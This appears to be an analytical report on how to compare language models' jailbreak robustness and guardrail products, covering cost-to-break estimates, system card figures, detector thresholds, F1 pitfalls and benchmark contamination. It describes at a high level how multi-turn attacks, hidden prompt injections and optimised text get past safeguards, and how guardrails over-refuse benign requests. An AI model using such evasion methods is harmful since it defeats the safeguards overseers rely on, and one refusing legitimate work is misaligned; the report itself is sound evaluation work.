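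By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The cyber figure for Grok is $206, but the launch post gives $24, probably because it uses the simple average. Without the first screen, the median across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini at every setting the team tried, so the order is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

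Another problem is that the cost of breaking a model depends on its price per request. If a developer halves the price, the cost of breaking the model also halves, even if the safeguards stay the same. Prices can fall between versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, announces a lower price along with the new version. Anyone who tracks this metric across versions should therefore also check the number of jailbreaks found.

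The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol has a different meaning, because no jailbreak was found whose cost could be measured. It comes from the statistical rule of three. If n candidates all fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3 in n of all such candidates work, because at a higher success rate the chance of n failures in a row would be under 5%. After 1,000 failures, the success rate is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would need at least 333 candidates on average. FAR.AI converts this to a cost of about $14,200.

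That figure is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay far less. Even if the true average were 333 candidates, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first 35. The limit also depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, because a longer series of failures would have raised it. It doesn't provide a way to rank the two winners, as Timm and colleagues report the same $14,200 for Grok and Gemini in biology.

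These calculations assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's toolkit and doesn't learn from refusals. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target because they cost too much to run at this scale. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not as hard as it could be. Timm and colleagues present it as a minimum standard that a model can meet and still be insecure. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, and their automated judge missed about a quarter of the successful attacks in a hand-labelled sample.

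Leaving out adaptive attacks matters because they can change the ranking, as they did for the browser agents in *BrowseSafe++*. Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker reacts to the answers. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Anthropic's models were the strongest against single prompts, with attack success rates in the low single digits, but attacks in conversations succeeded 11% to 16% of the time. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but best of all in conversations, at about 8%. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. The model swap was equally clean in both tests, so each compares the models fairly in one environment E, but another model may win in a different E.

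The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft framework for grading jailbreaks in November 2026. It scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four criteria: how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Cost to break relates mainly to the last criterion. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the group is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scores before then.

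### Robustness figures in system cards

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. The detailed figures in a single card can differ widely. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 splits its prompt injection results by where the model works, how many attempts the attacker gets and whether safeguards are on. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. When the attacker had up to 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

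A rival model with a reported result of 5% could therefore be better or worse than Opus 4.6, depending on which of these conditions the result matches. Often it will match none of them, because each laboratory has its own tests.

System cards also tend to compare a model with its predecessors. Anthropic compares Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6. Customers can use these comparisons to judge whether an upgrade is an improvement, but the results are not always on the same scale. For example, the improvement Anthropic reports in Sonnet 5's robustness to prompt injection is based partly on a new benchmark.

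Published figures may also describe different versions of a system. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website than through the API, because the website adds safety instructions to the system prompt. OpenAI first measured the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards that customers get. That is a sensible way to find out what the model could do if misused, but a reader who pairs that capability score with a robustness score from the public product is combining results from two different systems.

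Outside testers may see even more versions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists three kinds of access that OpenAI gave to evaluators of GPT-5: the normal interface with its filters, the interface with the filters off, and a "helpful-only" model that also lacks the training to refuse. A jailbreak rate for "GPT-5" could refer to either of the first two. The third has no defences left to break, so testers can use it only to measure what the model is able to do.

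FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results both before and after they add protections. For example, in its tests of older models, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. But o1 correctly answered 70% to 75% of questions on the underlying chemistry, compared with 45% for Gemini, so removing o1's refusals would expose much more chemistry knowledge.

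Two companies' figures are comparable when someone has run the same test on both models. Anthropic cites one such outside benchmark, run by Gray Swan, on which Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest prompt injection rate up to that time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also covers 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. A single jailbreak attempt succeeds against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Buyers can seldom compare figures from two system cards, but they can compare these, as long as they want to compare the products and not the models inside them.

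### What else changes with the model

When a tester swaps one commercial model for another, the guardrails on the developer's interface usually change too. Call these G. What the tester measures is then

A(M₁ + G₁, E) − A(M₂ + G₂, E),

and a model with weak training and a good filter can beat a model with better training and no filter.

FAR.AI's data show how much this can matter. Timm and colleagues recorded the share of harmful requests that each company's interface rejected before the model produced any output. The table gives these shares for requests without a jailbreak, averaged over the two halves of the request set.

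| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |

Biology is the only domain where all four companies blocked most requests at this stage, and the only one where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of them. Gemini and Grok broke in every other domain, which suggests that their success in biology owes a lot to filters. But blocking plain requests isn't enough. Grok's interface rejected 39% of the chemical ones, and chemistry was still its cheapest domain to break by the second cost estimate. Early blocking isn't always necessary either, since GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks in chemistry with almost none. Its training or some later check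 must have stopped them. The results can't separate Fable 5 from its filters, because the underlying model never got to answer a plain request.

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a leaderboard that included both could rank one model twice. A tester who uses Anthropic's apps may also end up grading the replacement for a blocked answer. For Fable 5.2, the replacement comes from Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity and Opus 5 in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

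Reasoning settings also differ between models. Timm and colleagues ran Gemini and Grok at their highest reasoning level, but used a medium level for the first stage with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. If so, the difference put the two winners, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at a disadvantage, and the ranking stands. In other comparisons, a difference in settings could determine the ranking. In Cisco's tests, Grok 4.1 Fast ran without reasoning by default, and its attack success rate was about twice as high as with reasoning. A tester who uses default settings would rank it last of the 15 models, but one who uses each model's best settings would not.

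A developer can also change the system while its name stays the same. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it. FAR.AI sent its full results to the companies before publication, so some of its attacks may have stopped working by the time the results came out. A developer may also loosen a defence, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards a month after FAR.AI tested the model in July. That change may have removed only mistaken blocks, but a test of the old filters can't show this. A ranking of hosted models therefore needs a test date for each entry.

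Models don't always accept the same input. Some of FAR.AI's techniques turn a request into an image of text, and a model that can't read images is immune to these. A tester must either count them as failed attacks, which gives the model credit for lacking a feature, or drop them for every model and miss a weakness in the others.

Over-refusal is harder to deal with. FAR.AI's leaderboard contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would share first place. General capability tests only partly catch this, because few of their questions are close to the topics that safeguards cover. A model with excellent scores in coding and mathematics may still refuse a virologist's legitimate question. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject and reports two scores, one for harmful answers and one for needless refusals. It ranks models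 by the first score and shows the second beside it, so readers can decide how much refusal to accept.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the two in a weighted average, with more weight on refusing harmful requests. At its launch on 1 December 2026, the index covered 56 models. The company tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers, to match how a motivated attacker would use each of them. That seems right for judging the danger to the public, since anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without filters. But because the index compares bare open-weight models with closed models that already have guardrails, a firm that plans to add its own guardrail to an open-weight model can't tell from the gap in scores how its finished product would do.

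## Why guardrails are harder to compare

Suppose the company behind the email assistant has chosen an open-weight model, M, and now has to choose between two guardrail products, G₁ and G₂. Its engineers can keep the model, the scenarios and the attacks the same and measure

A(M + G₁, E) − A(M + G₂, E).

A difference in results between two guardrails, G₁ and G₂, on the same model M is harder to interpret than a difference between two models. G₁ may let fewer attacks succeed only because it blocks more of everything, and its advantage may disappear with a different M. The two vendors may also have designed their guardrails to block different things.

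### Strict and lenient settings

Most guardrails give each request a score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. To see the whole trade-off, a tester can vary the threshold and plot the detection rate (the share of attacks the guardrail catches) against the false positive rate, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve is an operating point, and a customer has to pick one.

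Suppose guardrail A catches 85% of attacks and blocks 16% of benign requests, while guardrail B catches 45% and blocks 1%. A could be the better detector, or it could just be stricter. To find out, testers need to compare their detection rates at the same false positive rate. If A's vendor lets them change the threshold, they can set A to block 1% of benign requests and measure its detection rate again. Otherwise, they know only that A would catch at most 85% of attacks at that setting, since a more lenient threshold can't catch more.

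One way to fill the gap is the equal-variance normal model. It assumes that the scores of benign requests form a bell curve, and that the scores of attacks form a second bell curve of the same width, d standard deviations higher. A single operating point is enough to calculate d:

d = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it. For A, d = 1.04 + 0.99 = 2.03. To block only 1% of benign requests, A's threshold must lie 2.33 standard deviations above the average benign score, or 0.30 above the average attack. About 38% of attacks score higher than that. B catches 45% at the same false positive rate, so under this model B is the better detector and A is only stricter.

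Real scores can fit this normal model poorly. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal calculations. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign request. For one family of attacks on Llama 3, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.918. Under the normal model, it should have caught more than half of these attacks at the test's false positive rate of 3.2%, but it caught 0.2%. On Llama 2, its detection rate for the same family jumped from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The 38% for guardrail A is therefore only a guess until someone moves the threshold and checks.

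The ROC curves of two detectors can also cross, so a buyer has to decide how many false positives are acceptable before asking which detector is better. In the tests on Llama 3, MTK had a higher average AUROC than a simple probe (0.962 against 0.938) and caught more attacks at a 5% false positive rate (74% against 68%). At a 1% false positive rate, however, the probe caught 42% of attacks and MTK caught 17%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* helps buyers compare detectors by reporting detection rates at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

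Testers can't draw the curve for some commercial guardrails, because these return a verdict without a score. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails, and could report only one operating point for each of the online services that return no score, such as Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail.

Setting two guardrails to the same threshold may not make them comparable, because a score of 0.5 can mean different things in different products, or even in separately trained versions of one product. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same prompt injection detector five times from different random starting points. The best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, although the five versions performed almost equally well.

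### Rare attacks and the F1 score

Many guardrail tests condense the results into an F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of benign requests blocked and FN the number of attacks missed. In a balanced test with 100 attacks and 100 benign requests, guardrail A catches 85 attacks, misses 15 and blocks 16 benign requests, for an F1 of 0.85. Guardrail B scores 0.62, so A appears far better.

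Attacks are usually rare in real traffic. The table shows how the scores change as the share of attacks falls while A's and B's detection and false positive rates stay fixed.

| Attacks as a share of requests | F1 of A | F1 of B | Share of A's blocks that are attacks | Share of B's blocks that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.62 | 84% | 98% |
| 7% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 29% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.5% | 4.3% |

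With one attack per 1,000 requests, A raises about 160 false alarms and B about 10. A still catches more attacks, but it raises roughly 375 extra false alarms for each extra attack it catches. That many may be acceptable to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, but hardly to stop an attack that removes a deadline from a summary.

The same arithmetic applies to real detectors. One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 of almost 0.99 on their main test. When one request in ten was an attack, 89% of the requests it blocked were attacks. That share fell to 7% when one request in 1,000 was an attack.

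Averages of F1 over several test sets are also hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, ranks guardrails by their average F1 on three sets. About 7% of the prompts in one set are toxic, while 200 of the 450 prompts in another are unsafe. If guardrail A had the same detection and false positive rates on both, it would score 0.43 on the first and 0.83 on the second. Guardrail B would score higher than A on the first set and lower on the second. The average therefore depends partly on the share of unsafe prompts in each set. Artificial Analysis also publishes the two kinds of error separately, which avoids this problem.

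### The choice of benign requests

A guardrail's false positive rate applies only to the collection of benign requests it was measured on. Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to block 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran the detectors on prompts that real users had typed into a public chatbot. One of them, MTK, blocked 12% to 27% of these prompts, depending on the model it was protecting.

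On Llama 2, MTK with this first threshold blocked 24% of the real prompts and caught 96% of the attacks. Resetting the threshold using real prompts lowered these figures to 5.4% and 57%. A vendor could accurately report "96% detection at a 5% false positive rate" from the curated prompts, but a customer who wanted a 5% false positive rate on real traffic would catch only 57% of the attacks.

Some legitimate requests are also much harder to tell from attacks than others. Shire and Kim collected 872 benign prompts from public datasets, on subjects such as security and system prompts. Their best detector blocked 31% of these, compared with 1.2% of the ordinary benign prompts in the main test. They chose the subjects to provoke errors, so few companies should expect a rate that high, but a firm whose staff discuss computer security all day might come close.

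A more lenient threshold wouldn't have solved this. In one training run, about a third of the difficult benign prompts, including some that Shire and Kim had written, scored above 0.9 out of 1, as high as real attacks. With F1 kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest false positive rate on the public prompts averaged 23%.

"Detection at a 1% false positive rate" can even mean different things in different papers. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets the threshold on the same benign data it uses for the test, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since a company would have to set it in advance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sets the threshold on one set of benign requests and keeps it when the attacks change. The second method is closer to what a customer experiences, and will usually make detectors look worse.

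### Blocks that prevent nothing

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks to a model without guardrails and 100 of them succeed. The tester then checks which of the 1,000 each guardrail would block.

| | Guardrail G₁ | Guardrail G₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, out of 1,000 | 900 | 800 |
| Blocked among the 100 that beat the bare model | 40 | 70 |
| Attacks that still succeed | 60 | 30 |

G₁ has the higher detection rate, but G₂ leaves the safer system. Most of G₁'s blocks were of attacks that the model would have resisted anyway. The company should care about the marginal protection,

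A(M, E) − A(M + G, E),

which is four percentage points for G₁ and seven for G₂. With another model, which resists and falls for different attacks, G₁ could come out ahead.

Wang and colleagues measured both quantities for a range of guardrails with nine kinds of attack. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, let through about 60% of attacks whether it was protecting Llama 3 or Vicuna. It reduced the average attack success rate from 24% to 16% with Llama 3, and from 65% to 34% with Vicuna, a weaker model. For one kind of attack on Llama 3, Prompt Guard blocked 58% of attempts, but the success rate was 2% with or without it.

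The protection a guardrail adds is easy to mismeasure. Some of the attacks in these experiments came from programs that write new attacks based on the responses they get. One of these programs succeeded in 53% of cases against Vicuna alone and in 83% against Vicuna with a filter in front of it. The filter let every one of these attacks through, so the program must have done better the second time for some other reason. Testers can avoid this problem by sending the same recorded attacks to the system with and without the guardrail. Measuring protection against attackers who know about the guardrail and adapt to it requires a separate test.

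Guardrails that use the model's internal calculations depend on the model even more directly. One such guardrail, GradSafe, let through 64% of attacks on Llama 3 and over 99% on Vicuna. Even a new version of the same model may disrupt such a guardrail. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) keeps a probe's threshold fixed while the model changes, and counts the guardrail as damaged if false positives at least double or fall by at least half. Fewer false positives aren't necessarily an improvement, because the probe may now give everything a lower score, including attacks.

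### Different rules for different products

Each guardrail vendor decides what its product should block, just as a model's developer decides what the model should refuse, and the vendors' lists vary a great deal. NVIDIA's documented instructions for one of its guardrails name 23 categories of unsafe content, including profanity, copyright and unauthorised advice, whereas Google's ShieldGemma has four. If a user asks for advice that only a doctor should give, NVIDIA's guardrail may be right to block the request and ShieldGemma right to let it through, but a test with a single correct answer has to mark one of them wrong.

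Kang and colleagues tried to give the answers a firmer basis by deriving them from more than 150 published policies in eight fields, such as finance, law and education. They point out that even a familiar category like privacy has different implications on social media and in a personnel department. The scores varied widely between fields. Azure Content Safety caught 11% to 13% of the unsafe social media examples and none of those in finance. That result is useful to a bank considering the product, but it doesn't show that the product does its intended job badly, because the finance examples include offences like insider trading, which a general content filter may not be meant to detect.

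A vendor can also offer the same guardrail at different levels of strictness. NVIDIA's Aegis has no single place in a ranking because its Permissive version caught 32% of the unsafe finance examples and its Defensive version caught 61%.

Harmful content and prompt injection are also different targets. The newsletter's hidden instruction for an assistant to ignore a message contains nothing violent, hateful or illegal, so a guardrail that looks for harmful content is unlikely to block it. In Shire and Kim's tests, Meta's Llama Guard 3, which was built for harmful content, caught 42% of injections.

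Even guardrails with the same purpose miss different attacks, and fixing one weakness may create another. MTK judges a prompt by comparing it with a stored set of harmless and harmful examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of one attack family to this set, MTK's detection rate for that family on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On another model, Mistral, the same change lowered both rates. A buyer therefore needs the results for each family, because an average can rise while protection against the attacks that matter most to the buyer gets worse.

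### Position, configuration and cost

A guardrail's results also depend on where it is placed. Wang and colleagues ran the guardrail WildGuard first on prompts alone and then on prompts together with the model's answers. It blocked more than 10% of harmless requests that sound dangerous when it checked only prompts, but under 5% when it also checked answers, probably because the answers made it clear that the requests were harmless. Checking answers adds more delay, since the guardrail has to wait for the model to finish.

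Artificial Analysis tested only prompts and left the space for the model's answer empty. This treats all the products alike, but it doesn't test how well a guardrail checks answers, which is half the job for some of them. A guardrail that checks tool calls needs another test, with legitimate and illegitimate actions instead of texts.

A guardrail's position also changes how its false positive rate affects the user. An agent may read 20 emails and files to complete one task. If a guardrail checks each of them and wrongly blocks 1%, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt 18% of tasks. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports both the rate per item and the share of tasks with at least one flagged item.

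The amount of text a guardrail receives also matters. *Confidently Wrong* cuts off every input after 512 tokens, or a few hundred words of English. If an attacker placed the hidden line near the end of a long newsletter, a guardrail with that limit would never receive it. An operator could split the newsletter and check each piece, but the extra checks would add delay and create more chances for a false alarm.

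Some guardrails need a safety policy from the customer before they work. In Artificial Analysis' comparison, several guardrails ran as their makers supply them, but Artificial Analysis had to write a policy for the others. It wrote one broad policy for each type of product and used it unchanged on all three test sets. That was a reasonable choice, but the scores of those products partly reflect the quality of the policy, and a customer with a better or worse one will get different results. For ShieldGemma, the policy covered more than the four categories the product advertises.

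Delay and cost are no easier to compare. Artificial Analysis ran most of the guardrails on its own hardware but had to reach OpenAI's moderation service through OpenAI's API, so the measured times don't cover the same steps. It also sent one request at a time, so the results are a poor guide to delays on a busy service.

Wang and colleagues gave each guardrail a single score with five equally weighted parts, two for security and one each for delay, memory use and false positives. The guardrail with the lowest attack success rate came last because it was slow and needed a lot of memory. Different weights could change the ranking.

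Finally, when a guardrail crashes or takes too long, the operator can let requests through unchecked (failing open) or stop them (failing closed). A guardrail that does well in laboratory tests may offer no protection during an outage if it fails open. Faults in the surrounding software can have a similar effect. During a red-teaming programme at Anthropic, one report seemed to show a jailbreak that worked on every question. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

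### The same model with and without its guardrail

A developer that tests its own model with and without a guardrail avoids several of these problems. The model, the rules and the attacks stay the same, and the developer can count refusals on its own traffic. Anthropic has published such tests of its constitutional classifiers. It trains these guardrails on examples that language models write from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a prototype and a later version.

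| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Sample of prompts from human red-teamers | Synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons |
| Attack success rate of the model alone | 14% | 86% |
| Attack success rate with classifiers | 0.5% | Under 5% |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

The success rates against the model alone differ so much largely because the team obtained the two sets of attacks differently. The red-teamers were trying to get past the classifiers and often did so by making a question more innocent, so many of their prompts drew little harmful information from any model. For the synthetic set, Sharma and colleagues discarded attacks that failed even on a model without safety training, which raised the success rate. The classifiers therefore reduced the rate by 13.5 percentage points in the red-teaming test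 and by more than 80 in the synthetic one. The two reductions are similar as a share of the attacks that beat the model alone, at about 96% and at least 94%.

The refusal rates show why an attack success rate should be reported with the guardrail's operating point. The red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the prototype, and none of their reports contained detailed answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype refused 44% of traffic, which made it unusable. The later version is practical, with few extra refusals and 23.7% more compute, but the red-teamers never attacked it. It also covers only chemical weapons. When the team used the improved method with the prototype's broader constitution, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

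The 2026 successor is harder to judge because Anthropic changed more than the guardrail. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems by how many serious jailbreaks red-teamers found. A jailbreak counts as serious if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Model it protects | Compute, relative to the first system | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
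|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system almost certainly adds much less compute than the first. If the first added about as much as the 23.7% Sharma and colleagues measured, the last adds less than 1%.

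The evidence on robustness is weaker. If serious jailbreaks were as frequent in the last system as in the first, red-teamers would have found about four in the roughly 198,000 queries they sent to the last one. They found one, but they would have had roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the two systems were equally robust. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. The protected model changed as well, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since the earlier work found that the classifiers contributed far more than the model's own training. That is plausible for Anthropic's models, but Wang and colleagues' results for Llama 3 and Vicuna show that it isn't true in general.

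The new system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by Anthropic's later version of the old design. The two systems in between refused even less than the new one. The often-quoted fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is larger because it compares the new system with the one in the 2025 paper.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closest to a fair comparison of guardrails. Cunningham and colleagues ran a probe and two separate classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers, and set each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one, using a tiny fraction of the compute. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so chemists and biologists would notice a difference between guardrails that refuse everyday traffic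 at the same rate.

The team then tested the guardrails in pairs. The probe and the larger classifier together let through fewer attacks than the pair of classifiers did, although the larger classifier alone had done slightly better than the probe alone. The two classifiers tended to give the same attacks low scores, while the probe was more likely than the other classifier to catch an attack that one classifier had missed. The team chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which inflates the pairs' results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier. A company that already runs one guardrail may therefore gain more from adding one that makes different mistakes than from adding the one with the best individual score.

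## What published guardrail tests have found

The main published comparisons disagree about which guardrails are best, often because the testers chose different prompts or interpreted the guardrails' answers differently. Another problem is that developers train guardrails on the same public datasets that testers use.

### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models (language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe) on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Young took 1,300 of the prompts from public datasets and wrote the other 145. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. It labeled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones.

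Accuracy is a poor measure of this drop, because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless and only ten of the new ones are. A guardrail that lets almost everything through gets those 500 right without detecting anything. The table uses Young's totals to estimate the share of harmful prompts that six of the ten guardrails caught. Its ranges allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts.

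| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
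| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(Young's totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts fit the reported accuracies, although the counts listed for each source add up to 100 more.)

Young concludes that all the models got substantially worse on new prompts. That is true of Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. The share of harmful prompts they caught fell by more than half for Qwen3Guard and by about half for WildGuard. But Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point loss of accuracy comes almost entirely from the difference in the mix of prompts.

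The new prompts may also be less harmful than their labels suggest. In one of Young's examples, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to access a company's vendor database. In another, someone asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a normal question for anyone in an IT department. Llama Guard 3 1B did best on the prompts with a business setting, catching a quarter of them, but it also blocked 36% of the harmless prompts in the whole test. Qwen3Guard's drop is too large to dismiss, but it may have been reasonable to allow some of the prompts it missed.

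### Training on the test

A guard model learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe, and public collections of jailbreaks are an obvious source of them. Suppose a developer trains a guardrail for the email assistant on 500 published newsletters with hidden instructions, and a tester later tests it on 100 newsletters from the same collection. The guardrail can get all 100 right because it has learned those particular texts, and still miss a hidden instruction that is worded differently. Such test-set contamination would produce high scores on public prompts and low scores on new ones, which is the pattern Qwen3Guard showed. One of Young's public sources consists of jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, so developers have had years to train on them.

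Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. The new prompts differ in style from the public ones, and a guardrail trained on neither set might also perform worse on the new prompts.

A guardrail can also benefit from a public dataset without having seen any of the test prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, containing 105,000 examples in total. When the test examples were new but came from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. The AUROC fell to 0.912, so the chance of a harmless prompt scoring higher than an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

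The probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Six datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe that recognises the format of an old email archive can label its messages correctly even if it cannot detect attacks. Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. The loss of accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 points depending on the dataset, and several standard corrections failed to eliminate it. Because the loss varies so much, a buyer cannot adjust published scores by subtracting a fixed number of points.

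Researchers still often test guardrails in the more favourable way, on data from the same collections used to train them. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trains one version of a guardrail on each of three public collections, including WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, and tests it on the same collections' test sets. Artificial Analysis uses test sets from these two collections to compare guardrails, so products trained on the matching training sets have an advantage, even if no test prompt leaked into their training data.

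Besides contamination, a guardrail can score badly on new data because the data doesn't contain what it was built to detect. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a prompt-injection detector from the company Protect AI had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, and an F1 of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* attributes the drop to memorisation. But JailbreakBench's harmful examples are plain requests with no injected instructions, so there is little reason to expect a prompt-injection detector to flag them.

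### Where the rankings agree and conflict

| Comparison | Guardrails | Test material | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 10 guard models | 1,445 prompts | Accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | 9 guardrails in 13 configurations | Nine kinds of jailbreak and 1,805 harmless prompts | Average of five scores for security, speed, memory and false positives |
| Kang and colleagues (GuardSet-X) | 19 guardrails | Over 100,000 examples from eight fields | F1, plus resistance to attack for five of them |
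| Artificial Analysis | Guard models, OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose models | 7,232 prompts from three public sets | Average F1 |

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, does well in three of these tests. It came second in Young's, and its prompt-checking version had the third-lowest attack success rate (14.3%) of Wang and colleagues' 13 configurations. Kang and colleagues took unsafe examples that five leading guardrails had all caught, and added text optimised to get them through. WildGuard missed 19.8% of the altered examples, compared with 64.5% for the next best, LLM Guard, and 92.8% for IBM's Granite Guardian 5B. A buyer could reasonably shortlist WildGuard, although it caught fewer than half of Young's new harmful prompts.

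IBM's 5B model had an average F1 of 0.749 on GuardSet-X before the attacks, among the best of the 19, but it came seventh of ten in Young's test. One reason for the difference may be how Young handled unclear answers. The model caught 49.9% of the harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, so the other 38% apparently got no verdict that Young's software could read. In about 11% of all cases, the model replied to the prompt as a chatbot would, sometimes with harmful content, instead of judging it. If an operator blocked everything without a clear verdict, this guardrail would stop about 87% of the harmful prompts, along with a third of the harmless ones.

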